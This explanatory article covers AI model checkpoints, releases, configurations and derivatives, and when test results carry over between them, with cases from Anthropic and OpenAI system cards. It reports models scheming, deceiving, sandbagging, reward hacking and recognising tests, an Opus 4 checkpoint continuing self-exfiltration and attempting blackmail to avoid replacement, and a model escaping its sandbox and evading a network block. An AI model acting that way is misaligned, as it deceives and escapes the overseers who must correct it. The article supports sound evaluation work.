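# Checkpoints, releases and derived versions of an AI model, and what must be tested again for each

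## Weights, checkpoints, releases and derivatives: the basic terms

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them. Training sets the weights. A developer usually ends up with more than one version of a model, because it saves copies during training, makes variants for testing, revises the model after launch, shrinks it to run on cheaper hardware, and puts the same weights behind different filters for different customers.

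Thorough testing is slow. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations of the most serious risks. A developer that saves hundreds of copies of a model cannot spend a month testing each one, so it needs to know when a test of one form of the model is evidence about another.

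### From the first training run to a product

Larch is an invented model with 70 billion weights. Its developer starts with pretraining, the first and largest training run, in which Larch processes an enormous amount of text and the training software adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently answer questions or decline to answer them.

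At intervals during training, the developer saves a copy of the current weights. Each copy is called a checkpoint, though some developers prefer "snapshot", the word used in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An early checkpoint of Larch and a late one have the same architecture but may differ in most of what a test would measure.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains Larch on examples of good answers, then has it produce its own answers and rewards the better ones, judged by people's preferences or by an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Larch also learns to refuse some requests at this stage. Its refusals are stored in the same 70 billion weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so nobody can simply switch them off.

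Refusals make some tests less informative. If Larch declines a question about nerve agents, testers learn little about whether it could have answered. The developer therefore also makes a helpful-only version, without refusal training or other safeguards, to measure what the model can do. It does not release this version to the public.

Eventually the developer picks one checkpoint as the release candidate, which it intends to release if the final tests go well. If they go badly, the developer trains the model further, and the next release candidate is a new set of weights. The earlier tests are then only indirect evidence about the new candidate.

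Customers use a configuration of Larch, which consists of the weights and everything the developer adds around them. The developer adds a system prompt, written instructions that Larch receives before each conversation. It also adds classifiers, separate models that inspect requests or answers and can block or reroute them. When a classifier flags a request, the developer may send it to a different, usually weaker, model, which is called fallback. The configuration also includes tools such as web search, a level of reasoning effort (how much computation Larch spends before it answers) and rules about who gets access. Safeguards are measures against misuse or harmful behaviour. They include refusals, which come from the weights, as well as the classifiers and access rules around them.

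On launch day, Larch 1 becomes a released version, a named or dated form of the model that users can access. The developer publishes a system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards. A few months later, the developer trains the model a little further, releases the result as an update and adds an addendum to the system card.

The developer trains a smaller model, Larch Mini, on Larch's outputs. This is called distillation, and Larch is the teacher and Larch Mini the student. The developer also compresses Larch by quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 reduces the storage needed for 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 35. Pruning, another way to compress a model, deletes weights that contribute little. A new set of weights made from an existing model by distillation, quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning (further training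 on additional data) is a derivative. If the developer publishes Larch's weights for download, outsiders can make derivatives too, and the download does not include the classifiers and access rules.

### Why a product name does not identify a model

Every form in this story could be called Larch, and real model names are no more exact. Bengio and colleagues use GPT-5 as their example of a single model, in contrast to ChatGPT, the product that contains it. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as "a unified system" made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, mini versions that take over when a user reaches a usage limit, and a router that selects a model for each question. Developers can also use nano, an even smaller version of the reasoning model.

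These models differ greatly. On short factual questions without web access, the reasoning model answered 55 per cent correctly and nano 11 per cent. When testers used known tricks to get help with non-violent crime, the fast model produced unsafe output in 6.6 per cent of cases and the reasoning model in 0.5 per cent. A claim that "GPT-5 resists such tricks" could be based on either figure.

Different names can also refer to the same weights. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". The weights behind a name can change over time, too. OpenAI cautions that its comparison scores for live models such as o3 come from the latest versions, so they may differ from the scores it published at launch.

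The EU code addresses this by letting the word "model" cover several versions. For assessing risk, it means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, those among them with few or no safeguards, and any versions in wide use. For comparing two models, it means a single version. This is a sensible way to count risks, but a test result always applies to one configuration, which a reader cannot identify from the product name alone.

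### Three kinds of change

Two forms of a model can differ through retraining, reconfiguration or conversion.

Retraining is further training that changes a model's weights. Its aim may be narrow, such as better answers about tax law, but it can change any of the weights, and nobody can tell from 70 billion small differences which behaviours have changed.

Reconfiguration changes the safeguards or settings around the weights but not the weights themselves. The developer can at least list what it changed, such as a paragraph in the system prompt, a classifier's threshold or a new tool, but the effects still need testing. Under the code, risk assessments should take account of surrounding software and the computing resources available during use, because both can affect how well safeguards work. OpenAI used both retraining and reconfiguration to address sycophancy, the habit of flattering users.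 In 2025 it withdrew a newly deployed version of GPT-4o and adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service, and it later used post-training to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5. OpenAI says system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's outputs less than post-training does.

Conversion means storing the weights in another format, or running them on different chips or with software that rounds numbers differently. It is meant to lower costs without changing the model's behaviour, so any change in behaviour is unintended. For example, if the compressed Larch refuses less often than the original, nobody will know unless someone checks.

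The table compares the forms of Larch with the version first released.

| Form of Larch | Retraining (new weights) | Reconfiguration (new safeguards or settings) | Conversion (new format or serving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model or earlier checkpoint | Yes | Usually: testers often run it without the product's classifiers | No |
| Helpful-only version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release candidate that passed | No | Sometimes: the final safeguards may come later | Sometimes |
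| Same weights for vetted customers | No | Yes | No |
| Later update | Usually | Sometimes, and sometimes this alone | Sometimes |
| Larch Mini | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Compressed Larch | Sometimes, to repair losses | Sometimes | Yes |

The entries classify changes by kind, regardless of size, so an hour and a month of further training both count as retraining.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard strength

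Whether a result carries over also depends on what the test measured. Capability is what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. A model that refuses a task can have the competence without the performance. Larch scores zero on the nerve-agent questions because it refuses them, but its knowledge of chemistry is unchanged. For this reason, the European Commission's code asks developers to give their evaluation teams access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to spot refusals that lower a capability score.

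Propensity is what a model tends to do. The distinction in this form comes from *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which publishes scales for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, conscientiousness and a tendency to answer without the necessary information. Safety work is more concerned with harmful propensities. The EU code lists tendencies to deceive, to resist changes to goals and to collude with other AI systems.

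A model's chance of success on an ordinary ability test rises with its ability, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious chooser takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, and both do worse than someone in between. The method therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound, b<sub>l</sub> and b<sub>u</sub>, on a scale from −3 to +3. A model whose propensity θ lies between the bounds should succeed if nothing else about the task prevents it, and a model outside them should fail. When testing a new version, a developer cannot assume that a change is harmless because it made the model more cautious, since it may have moved θ past the bound at the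 cautious end.

In the experiments behind this method, researchers moved language models along the scale with prompts alone, so reconfiguration can shift a propensity without any change to the weights. The researchers were deliberately trying to steer the models, and an ordinary edit to a system prompt may have a much smaller effect.

Capability also predicts propensity poorly. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure use dangerous tools available to them, found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from propensity for unsafe behaviour. The finding compares different models, so it is only indirect evidence about two versions of the same model. It is still a good reason not to assume that an update left behaviour unchanged because benchmark scores match.

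Safeguard strength is how hard a configuration is to misuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Safeguard strength overlaps with propensity, since a trained refusal is a tendency, but it is tested differently. Larch may refuse every plain request for malware but comply the first time one is cleverly reworded. Under the EU code, developers should therefore test safeguards "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and fine-tuning that removes the restrictions. Safeguard strength also depends on parts unrelated to the model's tendencies, such as a classifier or an identity check.

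Each of these properties can stay the same when another changes. Removing Larch's classifiers lowers its safeguard strength but leaves its capability and propensities unchanged. If fine-tuning removes its refusals, it may still do just as well at chemistry. Larch Mini could be worse at chemistry than its teacher but refuse just as firmly, if its training data contained enough refusals. Anthropic relied on such a separation when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos and expected a similar level in Fable because they share "the same underlying model", although their safeguards differ by design.

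It also matters which version was tested. If the helpful-only Larch fails at a dangerous task despite having good tools and plenty of computation, the released version will very probably fail too, provided it has nearly the same weights and no better equipment. If the helpful-only version succeeds, the tester learns less about the released version, whose safeguards might have stopped the attempt. Safeguard results, by contrast, carry over from weaker protection to stronger. If attackers cannot get harmful help from the most weakly protected configuration, adding another classifier to it is unlikely to make their work easier.

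OpenAI made a judgement of this kind for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, run with more parallel computation. OpenAI treated the safety results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" and did not rerun those tests in the new setting. The weights were the same, so the argument is fair for trained refusals, though only a rerun could confirm it. It would be weaker for dangerous capabilities. Extra computation at the time of use is one of the main ways developers have lately made models more capable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so gpt-5-thinking-pro might manage tasks that gpt-5-thinking cannot.

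## Checkpoints tested during training

### What a checkpoint file contains

A developer needs only the weights to test a checkpoint, but the file usually also holds the optimiser's state and the run's position in its training data, so that the developer can continue training from it.

The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights. At each step the training software calculates a gradient *g* for every weight, a number that shows how a small change in the weight would affect the model's errors. Gradients from a single batch of text are noisy. Adam, a widely used optimiser, therefore keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (*m*) and one of its square (*v*):

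*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

The constants β₁ and β₂, both slightly below 1, set how slowly the averages change. Apart from small corrections, Adam then subtracts η*m*/√*v* from the weight, where η is the learning rate. A weight moves steadily if its gradients keep the same sign and hardly at all if they alternate. A run restarted without *m* and *v* would have to build up both averages again, and its first steps could be poor.

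Training software often calculates with 16-bit weights but also keeps a 32-bit copy, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record small changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If the software adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. After a hundred such additions the 16-bit weight would still be 1, while the 32-bit copy would reach 1.01.

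For a model with a trillion weights, the file is therefore about seven times as large as the weights alone:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Running average of the gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Running average of the squared gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
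| Total | 14 | 14 terabytes |

The position in the data takes up almost no space, but without it a restarted run would repeat or skip some of the text. A hundred full checkpoints of this model would fill 1.4 petabytes. A developer can save space by keeping only the 16-bit weights of older checkpoints. The developer can still test these checkpoints, but can't use them to resume training exactly where it left off.

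### Choosing a checkpoint to release

The last checkpoint is not always the best one. In post-training, a model can learn to produce answers that an automatic judge scores highly but people do not like, so its training score may keep rising while its answers get worse. Developers therefore compare checkpoints on measures other than the training score, such as benchmarks, people's ratings and safety tests.

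Comparing checkpoints may not show that one is the most capable overall. When Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, some did better on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. To decide how strong the safeguards should be, Anthropic put the scores of every checkpoint into one report, so that a strong result from one checkpoint would not be missed because another did poorly.

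A developer can also release an average of several checkpoints. Each weight in the averaged model is the mean of that weight across the checkpoints, so values of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36 become 0.33. Averaging evens out some of the random variation between training steps. Meta made the final base models of its Llama 3 family this way in 2024. The method works best for checkpoints with a shared training history, because weights at the same position in the file can have different functions in two models trained separately from the start.

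The average of several checkpoints is a new set of weights, and it may behave differently from each of them. In a toy model whose output is the product of two weights, checkpoints with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both output 0, but their average, (1, 1), outputs 1. Real checkpoints from late in one run are much closer together than this, and averaging them usually does no harm, but tests of the individual checkpoints don't cover the averaged model that the developer plans to release.

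### Why developers test before training ends

Testing earlier checkpoints can show when a model began to do something, which testing the final checkpoint alone can't. Suppose the finished Larch gives dangerous medical advice, and its developer has kept 63 earlier checkpoints. The developer can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests are enough to find where the fault appeared, provided it persisted from then on. The developer can then look at what Larch was learning at that point, go back to a checkpoint from before the fault and train again.

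Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay about how to align early human-level AI systems, proposes a strategy in which the developer audits the model at several points during fine-tuning, looks for the cause of any warning sign, rewinds as far as necessary and tries again. In an early example, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 exploited loopholes in coding tasks instead of solving them, and Anthropic partly fixed the problem by adjusting its fine-tuning.

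An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 occasionally referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company, and to made-up instructions to play down concerns about animal welfare. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts released with one of its research papers on deceptive AI. The transcripts had entered the pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. Anthropic added training examples that paired the paper's prompts with answers based on the behaviour of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the transcripts had not influenced. This removed most of the behaviour, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to the paper because the model had seen the material.

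Problems discovered late are harder to deal with. In some test scenarios, Opus 4 received notes saying that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, and it generally continued the escape. Ordinary training did little to discourage this. Anthropic added targeted training only very late, and the released version still largely showed the behaviour. Anthropic did not consider it an immediate threat, because the model rarely started such attempts and the company trusted its security to stop them.

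Repeated tests can also reveal a trend that a model's answers do not show. While training Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic noticed signs that the model was considering how its work would be graded. To measure this, researchers used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity at one point in a text into a short written description. They picked 50 random points in the model's output on each coding task and had Claude judge the description of each. Awareness counted as "nominal" if the description only mentioned a grader, and as "exploitative" if it showed the model working out how a grader would view its actions.

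The researchers had sorted the coding tasks by the risk that a model could earn more reward by exploiting an AI grader. In the high-risk tasks, both kinds of awareness rose from checkpoint to checkpoint, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor checked the model's written reasoning for references to instructions that did not exist. The number of cases it flagged also rose but was far lower, so a developer who read only the written reasoning would have seen a much smaller problem.

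To find out whether this affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to grading. The model then hedged less over minor decisions, and it less often pointed out its own good conduct or said it was following instructions. Its reward on those tasks fell. Training had apparently encouraged some habits because graders rewarded them. The researchers saw no sharp rise in misaligned behaviour after suppressing the patterns, and found little grader awareness in transcripts of real use inside the company.

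Anthropic made these measurements on another version of the model, which differed from the final Mythos 5 in ways that could change the results. The tool can also produce false descriptions, although a simpler method of reading the model's internal activity broadly agreed with it here. The rise is therefore good evidence of what this kind of training can do, but weaker evidence about the released model. It also means a good result from an early checkpoint may not last, because further training can teach a model more about what its graders reward.

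### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

The best-documented case of a checkpoint failing a safety test comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, to look for blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo tested an early checkpoint's tendency and ability to sabotage and deceive.

Most of the tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", in a scenario where deception would help it reach that goal. Apollo found that the checkpoint deceived strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied. The checkpoint was also far more inclined to scheme, meaning to work covertly against its developers' intentions, and it sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterwards. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future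 copies of itself or tried to write self-propagating computer worms. It could also underperform on purpose when a document in the scenario indicated that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

Apollo did not think the checkpoint could cause a catastrophe. The worms and forgeries probably would not have worked, and the checkpoint was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. But it schemed so often that Apollo concluded, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally."

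Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, and attributed most of it to the checkpoint obeying harmful system prompts. When a prompt told it to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities in a simulated environment, and made extensive attempts to find weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

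Anthropic also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial, with toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co.", and that none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. These are fair reasons to doubt that the results show how often the model would scheme in ordinary use, but they do less to explain why it schemed more than earlier models, an increase Anthropic called "highly concerning".

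Restoring the missing dataset was not enough, so Anthropic made several other changes to fine-tuning. It also used a small number of prompts from its automated audit in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards better answers. In this audit, an AI agent plays the user, invents scenarios and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The agent starts from a list of 207 human-written instructions, and another model scores the conversations.

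Anthropic repeated many of its own tests on the final model. It did not have results from Apollo's.

| Test | Early checkpoint | Final Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's sabotage and deception scenarios | More strategic deception than any frontier model Apollo had studied | No results |
| System prompts for apps that harm their own users, such as one selling sham medical products | Complied in almost every case | Back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models |
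| Prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer | Serious weakness | Slightly worse than earlier models |
| Questions about its goals | Various goals, some malicious, including ending human civilisation | Usually harmless goals, with occasional odd exceptions |

Anthropic relied on scenarios similar to Apollo's in its automated audit, and believed that the final model's behaviour was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". The results in the table make that plausible, since the fault that explained most of Apollo's findings had largely gone. But Anthropic had said that this fault did not explain all of them, and some of the training prompts had come from the audit. Running Apollo's tests again would have been a more direct, external check. Apollo's advice applied only to the checkpoint it had tested, so it neither opposed nor approved the release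 of the final model.

### The selection objection

If a developer runs the same tests on many checkpoints and keeps adjusting the training until one passes, the released model is certain to pass, whether or not it is safe. It may have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests cover, or it may recognise tests and behave differently elsewhere. A pass reached this way is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first attempt.

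Suppose a test catches nine out of ten flawed checkpoints, so each flawed one passes with probability *q* = 0.1. If the passes are independent, all *n* flawed checkpoints fail with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and at least one passes with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each checkpoint that should fail a test has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65 per cent. With twenty checkpoints it is 88 per cent. A test that looked strict when the developer used it once will therefore probably pass at least one checkpoint it should fail if the developer uses it often enough.

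This is the chance that a developer with only flawed checkpoints finds one that passes. The chance that a passing model is flawed also depends on how many safe models the developer produces. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10 per cent of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developer intends. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a passing model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. This figure stays the same however many times the developer discards a model that fails and trains a new one from scratch using another idea.

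The result changes if the developer trains the model to pass the test. The post assumes that the test is easy to get around, so a small change in the weights would let a misaligned model pass. Training would then probably hide the fault instead of removing it, and the chance of an aligned model would be about 10 per cent, the same as without a test. The post compares this to finding a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The method works until someone puts up a poster announcing the sentence and a prize, because then anyone can look up the answer.

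Successive checkpoints from one run fit neither version exactly. They share most of their training and probably most of their faults, so they are not fresh attempts. If a shared fault always gives the same test result, ten checkpoints pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one passes is 10 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for independent attempts. Corrections between tests can instead raise the chance of a pass. If each correction makes a flawed checkpoint better at this particular test, so that *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 85 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if *q* stays at 0.1.

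Shared faults also affect how strongly a pass indicates safety. A comment under the post suggests that training ideas may well succeed or fail together, because alignment could be easy or hard in general. Suppose that a developer's method is equally likely to produce only safe checkpoints or only flawed ones, and that the test makes independent errors at the rates in the post's example. If the first checkpoint passes, it has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If an outsider learns only that at least one of ten passed, the chance is 61 per cent. If the outsider learns that three failed before the fourth passed, the chance is about 1 per cent, because three safe checkpoints in a row would hardly ever fail the test.

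That last figure assumes that the developer changed nothing between attempts, and a real fix would raise it. Still, readers of a system card need to know how many checkpoints failed and what the developer did about the failures, as well as how the final checkpoint scored.

Anthropic restored a dataset that was missing from Opus 4's training, which corrected a known mistake and should improve behaviour well beyond the tests that exposed it. It also trained the model on prompts from the audit, which is more likely to improve results on the audit without improving behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic argued that it had used too few of these prompts to matter much, and that the auditing agent changes its approach when the model refuses. As a precaution, it also wrote new instructions for the agent to test for the same problems in different ways.

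Anthropic released Opus 4 even though some test results were still bad. In one scenario, the final model read emails revealing that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The scenario gave it no other way to avoid being replaced, and its system prompt told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. The selection objection has little force for this test, because the released model clearly failed it, but it matters more for tests on which the model improved after corrections.

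### Checks that hold up better

Using several different tests reduces the problem. If two tests each catch nine out of ten flawed checkpoints and make independent mistakes, a flawed checkpoint passes both with probability 0.01, and the chance that at least one of ten flawed checkpoints passes both is just under 10 per cent. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* concedes the selection objection and relies on this kind of variety to answer it. It suggests, without measurements, that a developer with a full set of excellent tests might plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without doing much damage to them, but that with only two or three tests, even a handful of rounds could be too many. Tests may also share a weakness. Anthropic found that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by looking at Claude Sonnet 5's internal patterns. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far,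 but a flawed model that acted on the difference could pass many tests at once.

Held-out tests are tests that the developer does not use to guide training. Anthropic applied this rule to an AI system that searches for better ways to train models. For each kind of misalignment, the system tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, while one more was hidden from it. A method that fit only the visible benchmarks should do worse on the hidden one. A held-out test becomes less useful once the developer changes training in response to a failure on it, because the test is then guiding training too. Anthropic's essay on bumpers therefore recommends introducing new tests late if a model has needed many corrections.

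Not every test needs to stay hidden. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the forum post, argues that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing. A developer can reasonably train a model directly to refuse plain requests for malware, but a test for hidden goals loses much of its value if the developer trains the model to pass it.

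Examining a model's internals can show that it gave a good answer for a bad reason. In one coding task, Claude Mythos 5 found the reference solution in the project's history, matched it and described its choice as ordinary engineering. Anthropic applied the natural language autoencoder to that passage, and the output described reasoning that had to look like good practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". Such tools still miss things. For example, the researchers could not detect grader awareness when they tried to measure it with a sparse autoencoder. A developer that trained a model until the warning signs disappeared from its internals would also face the same selection problem.

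Outside testers bring scenarios that the developer did not write. Anthropic now gives external evaluators versions of a model with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. During one such test, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Apollo's work on Opus 4 showed that an outside test is most useful when the testers can return to test the final weights.

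In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, an OpenAI safety researcher proposes testing the training process as well as the model, using simulations to watch for long-term consequences that researchers could not safely test in reality. A good test result for a new model is easier to believe if its training process produces good models nine times out of ten than if it does so once in ten. But training a trillion-weight model ten times to measure the failure rate would be too expensive. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier* suggests a cheaper method, borrowed from the testing of self-driving cars. Developers would keep a map of the situations they have tested, sorted by features such as who is asking and for what. Each failure would add new kinds of situation to the map, and the untested areas would count as remaining risk.

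Monitoring a model in use tests it in situations that nobody designed. Anthropic used checkpoints of Mythos 5 inside the company before release and automatically reviewed most of that traffic. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses, the monitoring system found the model getting around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, the model disguised the destination of its web traffic to get past a network block. The system found no long-term deception and no deliberate underperformance in tests. But monitoring detects a problem only once the model is already in use, inside or outside the company.

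## Testing a stand-in: near-final and helpful-only versions

Some tests take so long that the model changes before they end. In red teaming, people spend days or weeks trying to get harmful help from a model. Persuasion studies need volunteers, and tests of whether a model can help with weapons need experts to judge its answers. If Larch's developer starts a study on a March checkpoint and keeps training until April, the results describe the March checkpoint. The developer can delay the release and pay for the study again, or argue that the results also hold for the April version.

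Developers also use the helpful-only version as a stand-in, because refusals would hide some of what the model can do.

In both cases, the developer needs to know how the two versions differ and whether the difference would raise or lower the result. Suppose red teamers could not get useful help with a weapon from the March checkpoint. If later training only changed how Larch formats its answers, they would probably get no further with the April version. If later training taught Larch to follow long instructions, they might succeed, because the March version may have failed for lack of that skill. The margin also matters. If a score of 60 per cent would be alarming, a stand-in's score of 10 leaves room for the released version to do somewhat better, while a score of 57 leaves almost none.

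A stand-in can give misleading results on refusals if it is more cautious than the release. For example, a March checkpoint may refuse 99 per cent of harmful requests, but that is poor evidence about an April version that the developer has since trained to refuse less. The developer can check for such changes quickly by running its automated tests on both checkpoints. If the scores differ, it may need to repeat the slower human studies too.

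### The o1 system card

In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The system card puzzled readers because o1 often scored worse than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released earlier. The analyst Dylan Patel asked what OpenAI had done to the model, and suspected heavier quantisation or less thinking time.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. It had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. "I am not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better," Roon wrote. Another user asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that fast progress meant the company had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous,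 not to show off its abilities.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that this defence made matters worse, because OpenAI had tested a weaker model, put the released model's name on the results, and used them to support the claim that the released model was safe. Such a claim needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but the card described these test results as "a lower bound for potential risks", because better prompting or further fine-tuning could bring out more capability.

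Mowshowitz was right that the checkpoint's scores understated the released model's abilities. A checkpoint that follows instructions poorly will fail some tasks it knows how to complete, and Roon confirmed in a reply that the released model was better. OpenAI's conclusions could still have been correct if the scores were far enough below the danger level. The card rated o1 a low risk for cyberattacks and autonomous action, and a medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

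METR, an outside organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, estimated that about 70 per cent of the failures it saw were probably spurious. Some occurred because the model used its tools incorrectly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so a better set-up might have prevented some of these failures.

The card also confused careful readers. Mowshowitz wrote a first draft about o1 before realising that many of the results described another checkpoint, then assumed that METR had tested the final version. METR too had received an earlier checkpoint. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model, and had no substantive answer two days later.

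OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, from January 2025, names two checkpoints, "o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint" and "o3-mini", the launched version. Both use the same base model, but the launched version includes small improvements from further post-training. OpenAI did red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants on the near-final checkpoint, and judged that the conclusions remained valid for the launched version. It ran every other evaluation on the launched version.

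This division of work is sensible because the automated tests are easier to repeat, but the stated reason for it is weaker than it sounds. Two checkpoints with the same base model can differ in how readily they refuse and how persuasively they write, because post-training shapes both. A small change to the model may also have a larger effect on its behaviour. Comparing the two checkpoints on the same automated tests would provide better evidence.

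### Public scores from unreleased versions

The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks, and two cases from 2025 show how large the gap can be. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested this preview on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

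The o3 that customers received in April 2025 scored much lower. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41 per cent at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82 per cent of those right, but ARC Prize left the figure off its leaderboard because the tasks it answered first tended to be easier.

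OpenAI confirmed that the preview and released versions of o3 were different models. The released model could process images, used less computation, and had been fine-tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model on it directly. Several of these changes could have lowered the score, and the published results do not separate their effects.

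OpenAI said in December that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10 per cent in April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Both the model and the test had changed between the two measurements. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's caution that one version of the test had 180 problems and the other 290. It also quotes Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI researcher, as saying the company had optimised the production model more for speed and real-world use.

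Customers who relied on the December scores would have expected too much from the released o3. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a stand-in stronger than the release, as this one was, would be less worrying because it overstates the danger, while the o1 tests understated it.

In the second case, the company had customised the stand-in for the test. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. That rating put the experimental version in second place. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

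LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, so style explained part of its success. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its policies and add the downloadable version. Meta denied having trained on test sets, and attributed the uneven quality that users reported to services that had not yet set the model up properly.

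The gap in rank somewhat exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal ratings. But the gap is still large enough that the experimental version's rating was a poor guide to the model people could use.

| Benchmark | Version behind the announcement | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3-preview: 76% with low computation, 88% with high | o3: 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |
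| FrontierMath | Prerelease o3: over 25% | o3: about 10%, on a changed set of problems |
| LMArena | Experimental Maverick: rating of 1417, 2nd place | Maverick: 32nd place |

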